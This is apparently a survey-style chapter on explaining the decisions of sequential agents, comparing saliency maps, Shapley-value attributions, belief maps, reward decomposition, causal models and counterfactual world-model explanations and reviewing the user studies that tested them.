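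Baier and colleagues observe that developers who explain a classification rarely question what the explanation is for, and assume it should communicate which features mattered. An agent's explanations can have many purposes, such as challenging a user or helping a team cooperate, and an explanation that does one of these well may do the other badly. Agreement on the purpose would also have made classifiers convenient to study, because researchers could try several methods on the same photographs and compare the results.

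Computing time can't be the only reason research concentrated on classifiers, because a computer can run a simple game 720 times very quickly. With reactive agents, researchers can also treat the policy network as a classifier of states, ignore the sequence, and reuse the tools they already have, as some early work on explaining reinforcement learning did. With a search-based agent, this approach misses whatever happened during the search.

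### Counting the papers

Anjomshoae and colleagues measured how much research there was on explaining agents. They searched three publishers' databases and Google Scholar with combinations of terms such as "explainable planning" and "robot", and collected 303 papers. After reading abstracts and texts, they kept 62 papers that dated from 2008 or later and made an original contribution, which ruled out surveys. Each paper also had to describe an agent or robot that deliberately communicates explanations of its behaviour, whether in words, on-screen pictures or coloured lights.

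Two of the 62 papers appeared in 2009, and no year up to 2016 had more than seven. The count rose to 12 in 2017 and 18 in 2018. Almost half of the papers thus date from the two years after DARPA's call, which suggests that the new interest in explainable AI was not limited to classifiers.

The papers explained these kinds of agent:

| Design of the agent | Papers |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 22 |
| Made for the paper | 18 |
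| BDI | 9 |
| Markov decision process | 3 |
| Markov decision process with a partly hidden state | 3 |
| Neural network | 3 |
| POSH (a scheme that ranks possible actions by priority) | 2 |
| STRIPS (a classical planning system) | 2 |

The table is a poor guide to how much work there was on any one kind of agent. It lists only two papers under STRIPS, but judging by their titles, at least four of the 62 are about explaining plans or planners, among them *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* by Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni. Some of these must be in the first two rows, which together hold 40 papers.

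Much of the research was also at an early stage. Anjomshoae and colleagues found that 32% of the studies had no evaluation, 59% had a user study (often of a fairly simple scenario), and 9% used computed measures. Thirty-nine of the papers drew on no theory of explanation from psychology or social science. At least two reviewers graded each paper, and they judged the presentation of results good in only 12 papers and poor in 27.

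These numbers don't measure the size of the imbalance, because Anjomshoae and colleagues deliberately excluded research on explaining machine-learning models. Their evidence for an imbalance is that they could cite five surveys of that research and knew of none on agents. By 2026, Baier and colleagues could refer readers to separate surveys of explainable planning (2020), explainable robotics (2022) and explainable reinforcement learning (2024). They still think the early emphasis on single decisions led researchers to overlook sequential ones, but this too is a judgement. Measuring the imbalance would require counting both kinds of paper by the same criteria, which neither group set out to do.

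### Older work on explaining plans

Explanations of sequential decisions may seem neglected partly because the newer field did not look for earlier work. Baier and colleagues complain that researchers overlooked sequential decisions, but they also say classical planning has a "pretty rich literature" on explanation. That literature goes back to programs from around 1990 that solved new problems by adapting old plans and stored with each plan an explanation of why it was valid. Later work justified a single action by its causal links, meaning the conditions it supplies for later actions. DARPA's call cites none of this work, although it does cite work on explaining expert systems and Johnson's pilot.

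The 2019 review was also bound to miss much of it. It starts in 2008, which excludes the early systems, and it requires deliberate communication, which excludes robots that avoid needing to explain themselves by choosing plans people already expect. Researchers call that property "explicability", and Anjomshoae and colleagues list "legibility", "predictability" and "readability" among the other terms in use. A search for "explainable" won't reliably find papers that use these terms.

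How much the newer field lost by this depends on what the old explanations were for. A program that adapts plans needs to know which steps of the old plan still work, and a proof that the plan is valid shows this. The bystander at the junction already accepts that the right-hand path leads to the depot, and wants to know why the robot didn't take the shorter left-hand one. Validity alone can't explain that, because the robot could also have reached the depot by going left. The early work also assumed an explicit model of actions and their effects, which a reactive agent with a learned policy may not have.

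Baier and colleagues think the larger loss now comes from divisions among agent researchers. Those in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics work on related problems but seldom borrow from each other, although all of their methods would in principle work outside the subfield that produced them. One example Baier and colleagues give is model reconciliation, in which the explainer finds where the user's picture of the task differs from the agent's and resolves the difference. It would suit a bystander who doesn't know about the ditch. Planning researchers have worked on it for years, but very few people have tried it on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

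## Classifier explanations applied to agents

Researchers can apply feature attribution to a policy network by treating each action as a label. This has helped them notice when an agent relies on the wrong part of its input, but has done little to help people work out what an agent is trying to achieve.

### Saliency maps for a policy

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. They were dissatisfied with gradient maps like those of Simonyan and colleagues, because following a gradient can lead to images that the game would never show. They alter the screen in a more natural way instead:

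1. Take the current frame and blur a small area around the pixel at position $(i,j)$. (A grey patch would add edges of its own.)
2. Run the network on the blurred frame, leaving all earlier frames as they were.
3. Measure how far the action scores moved:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

4. Repeat this across the screen at intervals of five pixels, and colour each area by its result.

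Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame blurred, and $\pi_u$ is the list of raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. These agents also estimate the value of each state, so the same procedure produces a second map, which shows what influences that estimate.

Suppose the left path at the robot's junction has a patch of ice where the robot may slide into the ditch. A map of the right turn might highlight the ice. This answers the bystander's question about which parts of the camera image affected the decision. But the formula squares the change in the scores, so the map doesn't show whether the ice made a right turn more or less likely. It also doesn't show whether the robot expects to slide, what it would do if something blocked the right path, or that it is heading for the depot. A robot rewarded for reaching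 the depot and a robot rewarded only for staying upright could both produce this map.

People fill in the missing parts of an explanation themselves. Greydanus and colleagues studied several agents, including one that played Pong, a simple form of table tennis. It beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. The maps showed that while setting up the shot, the agent responded to little except its own paddle, and hardly even to the ball. They concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is fully predictable. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by making the opponent move differently.

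### Isolating the chosen action

A map of this kind shows what affects the scores of all the actions together, but someone who asks why the agent took a particular action wants to know what affected that action specifically. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from chess in which White moves a bishop and traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but the older methods mark it as important because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays.

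Their method, SARFA, needs only the agent's action values. It removes a feature $f$ from state $s$ to get an altered state $s'$, and then makes two measurements. The first, which they call specificity, is how much the chosen action $\hat a$ loses relative to the others:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a), \qquad P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

The second, relevance, is whether the removal left the other actions' standing among themselves alone. SARFA computes the same kind of shares for the other actions only, measures how far the removal shifts them with a standard measure of the distance between distributions, $D_{KL}$, and converts this to $K = 1/(1 + D_{KL})$, which is 1 if nothing shifted. The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

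$$S[f] = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

At the junction, left is worth −1 and right is worth 5. Without the ice, left would be worth 8 and the share of "right" would fall from 0.998 to 0.047, so $\Delta p$ is 0.95. $K$ is 1 because there is only one other action, and the ice scores 0.97. An earlier method, by Iyer and colleagues, measures only how much the value of the chosen action changes. It would score the ice zero, because right is worth 5 with or without the ice.

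However, SARFA's second measurement can lower the score of a feature that explains the agent's choice. Suppose there is a third path, straight ahead, worth 2. Removing the ice now moves left from the worst of the rejected actions to the best, so $K$ drops to 0.25 and the ice's score falls to 0.39. The ice is still the reason the robot doesn't go left. Its score falls because it affects the value of a rejected action, but that effect is exactly what someone who asks "why right rather than left?" wants to know about.

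Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who solved puzzles with or without them. Players solved 57% of the puzzles with no map and 72% with SARFA's maps. They solved 41% with maps made by Greydanus's method and 25% with maps made by Iyer's, both worse than with no map. However, the maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a strong chess program whose move in a puzzle is usually the solution. The study therefore shows that SARFA gives good hints about chess positions, but not that it helped the players understand Stockfish.

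Stockfish is also a search-based agent. SARFA works on it because it needs only the action values that the search returns, so the map shows none of the lines of play that Stockfish searched. Puri and colleagues list other limits. SARFA only removes features, so it cannot show that an empty square mattered (or, for the robot, that the right path had no ice). Removing features can also create impossible states, and testing them one at a time misses those that matter only in combination.

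### Testing what people read into the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 46 claims that researchers had made from saliency maps of agents in 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three. Some claims were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

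They proposed that researchers state such claims in a form that an experiment could refute: X is bright on the map, so the agent has learned to recognise Y, which leads it to do Z. Researchers can then change the game itself, for instance by moving an enemy, and see whether the map and the behaviour change as predicted. Blurring the screen, by contrast, produces a picture that no state of the game would produce. They tested three claims, using versions of two Atari games that let them set the position of every object.

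The first was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and the tunnel can be bright on the map. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the brightness should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Instead, it faded when the wall moved left and grew when the wall moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't preserve the pattern either.

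The second claim came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, perhaps because the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, typically because it died early. But the score stayed about as bright on the map as before, and changes in brightness hardly correlated with changes in reward.

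The third claim, based on watching the maps, was that enemies in Amidar grow brighter as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its brightness, and moving the enemies nearer or farther barely changed their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring behaviour but cannot explain it by themselves. I think the results cast more doubt on the inferences drawn from the maps than on the maps themselves. The Breakout network may respond to a gap in the bricks only at one place on the screen, in which case the map was accurate and the claim that the agent aims at tunnels was too general. In Amidar the displayed score did affect the agent, as the map suggested, but the map couldn't show how. The experiments covered one type of agent, two games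 and three claims that the researchers picked because they looked interesting or were popular. They show that natural readings of a map can be wrong, but not how often.

### Attributing behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Brightness in a saliency map has no fixed scale and is hard to interpret, whereas Shapley values add up to a known total. To use Shapley values on an agent, researchers must choose which total to divide. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that earlier researchers had often chosen the wrong one. Several had run SHAP on an agent's value function and treated the scores as explanations of its behaviour. In a small grid where going north is always best, this method gives the north–south coordinate a score of −0.5 in the squares farther from the goal, although knowing the coordinate changes neither the agent's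 actions nor its performance.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, extend this work and distinguish three totals:

- Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a given action.
- The outcome is the return the agent gets.
- The prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer.

To compute Shapley values one also needs to know what would happen if only some features were known. For behaviour, they average the policy over the states that match the known features $s_C$, weighted by how often the agent visits them:

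$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Explaining the outcome means calculating the return the agent would get if it followed this averaged policy whenever it was in the state in question and its full policy everywhere else. Explaining the prediction means averaging the estimates in the same way as the policy, without changing the agent's behaviour.

Their example is a car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign says right, 10 miles, but both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second the sign says left, 2 miles, and a right turn leads off the map and ends the run. Each action costs 1 and arriving earns 10. The direction on the sign gets these scores:

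| Sign | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Outcome (return) | Prediction (estimated return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign makes the car turn right, so it gets credit for the behaviour but none for the outcome, because the return is 8 either way. The sign also lowers the prediction, because it shows that the car is still far away, while an observer who hadn't seen it would guess 8.5, the average over the two junctions. At the second junction, a car that couldn't read the sign would be equally likely to get a return of 9 or −1. The whole sign therefore adds 5 to the expected return there, and direction gets credit for half of that.

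The other half goes to distance, which gets the same scores as direction throughout the table even though the car steers by direction alone. Distance gets credit because on this route it also reveals which junction the car is at. If hidden features were instead filled in at random, ignoring their relationship to the known ones, a feature that the policy doesn't use would always score zero. But this may feed the policy impossible states, such as a sign that reads "right, 2 miles", so Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach. An engineer who wants to know which input the car uses should be wary of that approach, because its scores reflect what a feature reveals as well as how the policy uses it.

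Prediction scores can also miss what matters. In noughts and crosses between perfect players, every game is a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and every square gets a prediction score of zero, even when the agent must block a winning line. The outcome scores single out the opponent's two squares in that line. Beechey and colleagues warn that none of the three kinds of score reveals causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning.

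As with classifiers, exact scores take too much computation for most real problems. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to predict the scores instead. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. They also tried a version with 36 features, which have about 69 billion subsets. Training converged, but nobody can check the accuracy because computing the exact scores is infeasible. They add that user studies are still needed to find out whether the scores help people.

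### Guessing the agent's goal

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation as well as asking whether they like it. In one test, people predict the agent's next action. But an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone could predict many of them without knowing the goal. In another test, people pick the agent's goal from a list. Their choice can be marked right or wrong if researchers train each agent on a different reward.

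Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran this test with the Atari game Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Energy pills let her eat the ghosts for a short time. They trained four agents: one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, so guessing would score 25%. Participants also gave their confidence in each answer and rated how well they understood each kind of explanation, from 1 to 5:

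| What participants saw | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clip of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| A forecast of the agent's reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| A description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| A SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

If the 400 answers per method were independent, guessing would score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of such studies. Saliency maps and next actions both scored within that range. But participants who saw the maps were not simply guessing, because their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, they most often thought that the agent trained to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that networks rely on different parts of the screen than people would expect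 for a given goal, so people who interpret the maps by their own standards are misled.

Participants' confidence and their ratings of understanding were both poor guides to their accuracy. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, and 24% of those 188 answers were correct. Accuracy tended to rise with confidence only with the clips. Participants rated the next-action descriptions almost as highly as the clips, although their answers were nearly twice as accurate with the clips. They gave their lowest rating to the reward forecasts, which led to the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues cite two other studies of agents with different rewards, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, in which participants also did poorly despite high confidence.

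The ranking of the methods is less certain because it depends on the four goals. Reward forecasts scored 50.5% for the agent trained to lose a life and close to chance for the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from a minus sign. If all four goals had given positive rewards, the forecasts might have done no better than the saliency maps. The clips ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. They had an advantage because they show the agent acting over time, and a clip of an agent chasing ghosts nearly reveals its goal. The study had no condition in which people just watched the agent play, so it can't show how much the clips add to that.

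Towers and colleagues also note that they asked only four questions per method and did not check that participants were still paying attention, that some participants found the explanations confusing, and that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. SARFA was meant only to show what mattered for a single move, which is a good reason not to use a saliency map to identify an agent's goals. The study does not show whether the maps are faithful for single moves.

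### Finding a spurious cue

Attribution works better for questions about the input. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player. For some agents, they added a row of pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely action. The other agents saw random pixels there. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly, because the first group relied on the added pixels.

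They then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. The share who correctly judged that the second agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. With the maps, 67.7% also identified the added pixels as the main thing the first agent used. Part of the improvement may come from seeing the videos a second time. The added pixels were also easy to recognise once the maps highlighted them, because they clearly didn't belong in the game. A cue that looks like part of the game would be harder to spot.

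The maps also helped explain agents that played badly. They showed that several partly trained Ms. Pacman agents were not tracking the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to examine the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost. The displayed score in Amidar is a similar case, since a human player has little use for it when choosing a path.

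The same procedure would work at the junction. If the map highlights a warning cone beside the ice but not the ice itself, an engineer can move the cone to the right-hand path and see which way the robot turns.

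## Explaining one action by its expected consequences

A bystander who asks what the robot expected on the left wants to hear about the ditch. A reactive robot trained by reinforcement learning may have stored nothing about the ditch except two values, −1 for going left and 5 for going right. Neither value shows which possible outcomes it reflects. A value of 5 could mean a guaranteed delivery after five steps, or an even chance of 8 or 2.

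Researchers get around this by changing what the agent learns or by training a second model alongside it. Some of the resulting explanations use the agent's own estimates, and others use a separate model's prediction of what the action would lead to.

### What a value leaves out

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) used a small example to prove that one cannot in general work out from a learned value which future the agent expects. An agent starts at a fork, and each branch forks again into one ending with a reward of 2 and one with a reward of 1. After training, the agent's value for the start is 2, whether it is heading for the better ending on the upper branch or the one on the lower branch.

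Yau and colleagues conclude that no general post-hoc method can explain what an agent intended, but their proof supports a narrower claim because it considers a single value and relies on a tie. An engineer who has the whole policy and a simulator can send the robot left a thousand times and count the falls. But the count measures outcomes in the simulator, which may differ from the outcomes that shaped the robot's values in training. If workers have filled in the ditch since training and someone has updated the simulator, she will see that the left path is safe even though the robot still turns right.

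*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result for agents that can pursue many goals. It proves that one can extract a model of the environment from the policy of any agent that observes the full state and performs well enough across a large set of simple goals. The model becomes more accurate as the agent improves or handles more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result. These findings don't contradict Yau's proof, because choices under many goals contain far more information than one value. But they offer little help in explaining a robot that has only learned to reach one depot.

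### Recording expected states during training

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the expected future while the agent learns. Beside each action value they keep a "belief map" $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, which holds the number of times the agent expects to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a value, it updates the map by the same rule:

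$$\mathbf{H}_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \alpha\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*)\bigr] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{H}(s,a)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a single 1 at the current state and action, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in the next state, $s'$. This is the usual update for action values with a visit in place of the reward. If the map and the values both start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards gives exactly the agent's value at every moment of training. For a left turn at the junction, a fully trained robot's map would contain:

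| State | Expected visits | Reward per visit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second step on the left | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Depot | 0.7 | 10 | +7 |
| Ditch | 0.3 | −20 | −6 |
| Total | | | −1 |

The bystander can now learn that the robot expected a three in ten chance of ending up in the ditch. She would get the same answer after workers filled the ditch, and it would still be correct, since the robot turns right because of that outdated expectation.

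In a similar case, Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded hands, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the chance of going bust, which simulating the real game would not have revealed. In a taxi game, they subtracted the second-best action's map from the best action's. At one point the result showed two equally good routes, and at another it showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

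The maps must be in place before training starts, and they grow quickly. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, so its table of values has 3,000 entries, while a full set of belief maps has 3,000 × 3,000, or 9 million. Neural networks can approximate the maps, but the networks start from random numbers, so the guarantee no longer holds. Yau and colleagues warn that the method could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

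"Intention" is also too loose a word for what the maps contain, because they include side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a stricter test, under which an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action just as good. Suppose the right-hand path passes a kiosk. If the left path were certain to reach the depot, it would be worth 8 and the robot would lose nothing by taking it, so the robot intended to reach the depot. If the left path passed a kiosk instead, it would still be worth −1, so the robot did not intend to pass the kiosk, even though its map includes the visit.

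The agent may need to predict less to answer a contrastive question. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) proposes learning only how the futures of different actions differ, since whatever they share can't affect the choice. At the junction, such a model would represent going right as 0.3 more expected visits to the depot and 0.3 fewer to the ditch than going left, along with the extra steps. These differences would explain why the agent chose right rather than left, but not what it expects to happen on the right.

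### Splitting the reward by type

A list of expected states gets long in a large environment, and a list of expected rewards can stay short. Among works that explain agents by expected outcomes, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 that use states and 10 that use rewards. Most prominent among the latter is reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed for explanation. Before training, a designer divides the reward into types $c$ that people understand. The agent then learns a separate value $Q_c$ for each type and chooses the action with the highest sum:

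$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

The differences $\Delta_c$ explain why the agent prefers action $a_1$ to $a_2$. For the robot they are:

| Reward type | Right | Left | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| Steps | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Ditch | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Total | 5 | −1 | +6 |

Some agents have ten or more reward types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages:

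$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_M |M| \;\text{ such that }\; \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d, \qquad d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

For the robot, $d$ is 3, the penalty for the extra steps. Avoiding the ditch is enough on its own to justify the turn, because its advantage of 6 is greater than 3, whereas the advantage from delivery only equals 3. The robot can therefore explain that it turned right to avoid the ditch.

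A second set, $\text{MSX}^-$, shows why every advantage in $\text{MSX}^+$ is needed. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than $v$, where $v$ is the total of the advantages in $\text{MSX}^+$ minus the smallest one. In this example, the ditch is the only advantage in $\text{MSX}^+$, so $v$ is 0 and $\text{MSX}^-$ contains the extra steps. If the chance of ending in the ditch were 0.12, the advantages would shrink to 2.4 for the ditch and 1.2 for delivery. Neither alone would outweigh the 3 points for steps, so the explanation would need both.

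The agent chooses the action whose components have the highest sum. Whether the components also predict its future rewards correctly depends on how it learned them. An earlier method trained each component as if that component alone would control the agent from the next step on. The robot's step component would then be calculated as if the robot always took the shortest path, and its ditch component as if it always took the safest. Juozapaitis and colleagues observed the effect of this in a grid world with gold and treasure, where an agent standing next to the treasure kept walking into a wall instead of taking the treasure, which would have ended the run. Its gold component included the reward for fetching the gold later, and its treasure component the reward for fetching the treasure, so delaying seemed to earn both. Their own method updates every component using the action with the highest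 total, and they proved that the components converge to the correct values when they are stored in a table.

In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket, decomposition also revealed a problem that could not be seen in the total values. Designers often add small "shaping" rewards to guide learning, and in this game they reward things like low speed and closeness to the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these rewards determined almost all of the agent's decisions, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

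*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such explanations help people who are not AI experts. In the study, 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and then described how it made decisions. During the game, each participant saw bars for the agent's six reward types, saliency maps, both or neither. Those who saw the bars gave better descriptions than those who didn't, but only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with neither.

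Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent seemed "paranoid". It expected heavy losses from attacking its own side, even though it never did so when it had another option. It had tried such attacks at random while exploring in training, and its values still reflected them. The bars accurately showed the agent's values, but those values poorly predicted what would happen.

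More information did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Some participants complained that they could not tell which of the maps and bars mattered.

### Splitting the reward by time

Reward types don't show when the agent expects each reward. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, replace the single value with a list whose $k$-th entry is the discounted reward expected $k$ steps ahead:

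$$\gamma^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+k} \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

The list's last entry covers all remaining rewards, so the entries add up to the ordinary value. In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. At a discount rate of 0.95, the two options have similar values, 3.26 and 3.52. Their lists, (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81), show that the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

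The robot's lists are less helpful:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Right | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +9 |

On the second step to the left, the possible rewards average to zero, so the explanation doesn't show the ditch. Towers and colleagues suggest combining their method with reward types, which would split that zero into +7, −6 and −1. They also suggest predicting a range of possible rewards for each step.

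An engineer can adapt an existing agent by enlarging its network's output, changing how it learns, and retraining it. Towers and colleagues did this with Atari agents, and the new agents scored about as well as the old ones while running roughly 10% fewer training steps per second. The new agent chooses actions by the sum of its forecasts, so the forecasts are part of how it decides. They are only indirect evidence about how the old agent decides, even though the two agents' values were close.

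In Space Invaders, the forecasts showed a reward every eight or nine steps, which matches how often the agent can shoot. In Breakout, the agent's estimate of the next step's reward depended mostly on the ball, and its estimate for 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks. This information may help an engineer debug an agent, but the forecasts did little to help people identify an agent's goal in the Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues.

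### Causal models and what the agent did not consult

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains actions by chains of cause and effect, because a reply such as "It expected +9 on the fifth step" would seem strange to a bystander. Before training, a person draws a graph with arrows showing which variables affect which others, and labels each arrow with the action that triggers that effect. In the paper's version of the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building supply depots raises the number of depots, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. During training, a regression program estimates the strength of each effect from the agent's experience. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) notes that a complete model of this type would have 36 equations for StarCraft,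 one for each pair of its 4 actions and 9 variables.

To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward and reports the first and last links. To answer "why not build barracks?", it also computes the chain for barracks and reports the difference. The agent has one supply depot, but in the model the best conditions for building barracks include three depots, so the program answers that the agent is trying to get more depots in order to destroy more units and buildings.

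Madumal and colleagues showed 120 people clips of the agent playing, with one of four kinds of explanation, and then asked them to predict its next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0:

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
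| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal chain did significantly better than the bottom two. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people who only watched the agent had learned very little. Trust in the agent didn't differ significantly between the groups.

These explanations come from a model outside the agent. The StarCraft agent learned its policy without using the graph, and the method doesn't check whether the agent acts for the reasons given in the graph. Suppose the robot turns right because of a warning cone, and an engineer has drawn an arrow from "turn left" to "ditch". The explanation will be that the robot is avoiding the ditch. Madumal and colleagues tested whether their equations could predict the agents' next actions. With linear regression, accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft and 56.9% for a simulated walking robot. Good predictions make the explanation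 more useful, but they can't show whether the robot is responding to the cone or the ditch if the two always appear together.

### Showing what would have had to differ

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) show the user a picture of the world in which the agent would have done what she wanted. Their agent is built on DreamerV3, which learns to predict how its actions change the world and trains its policy on those predictions. They also train a reverse model on the same experience played backwards. Given an action and the state that would follow it, the reverse model generates the state that should have come before. If the bystander asks why the robot didn't turn left, the picture might show the junction without the ice.

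The researchers tested this on 70 people, using an agent that makes coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a simulated world. In each of four scenarios they had tampered with an object, and participants had to identify it and say what had happened to it. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw the generated pictures. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the researchers did | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
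|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The people who saw the pictures were also more satisfied, trusted the agent more, found the task less demanding and took no longer to do it. However, Singh and colleagues trained each agent in one unchanging layout so that it would fail when something was moved. A picture of what such an agent expected is therefore close to a photograph of the room before the move. Such a photograph might have helped just as much, but no group in the study saw one.

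The reverse model has to be trained alongside the agent on the same experience, so it is more closely tied to the agent than a hand-drawn graph is. But the policy doesn't use it to choose actions. The reverse model learns which states tend to come before others, which isn't quite the same as which states would make this agent choose a given action. Putting the agent in the generated state and observing what it does would test directly whether it chooses that action there.

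### Testing explanations against the policy

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) build a test of this kind into the explanation process. A language model drafts an explanation of a trained game-playing agent, using tools such as SHAP. It splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the game state and running the agent's policy. For instance, if the draft attributes an action to nearby iron, the program removes the iron. If the agent still takes that action, the claim is dropped or rewritten.

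Kim and colleagues score an explanation by having a language model derive five predictions from it about what the agent would do in edited states, then running the policy to see how many come true. They used three agents, one rewarded for finding diamonds, another for hoarding items and the third for not attacking monsters, so that general knowledge of the game would not be enough. Over 41 questions, the tested explanations scored 0.46 and the best alternative scored 0.20. For "why" questions, testing raised the score from 0.13 to 0.54. The untested explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running the policy did not improve the score.

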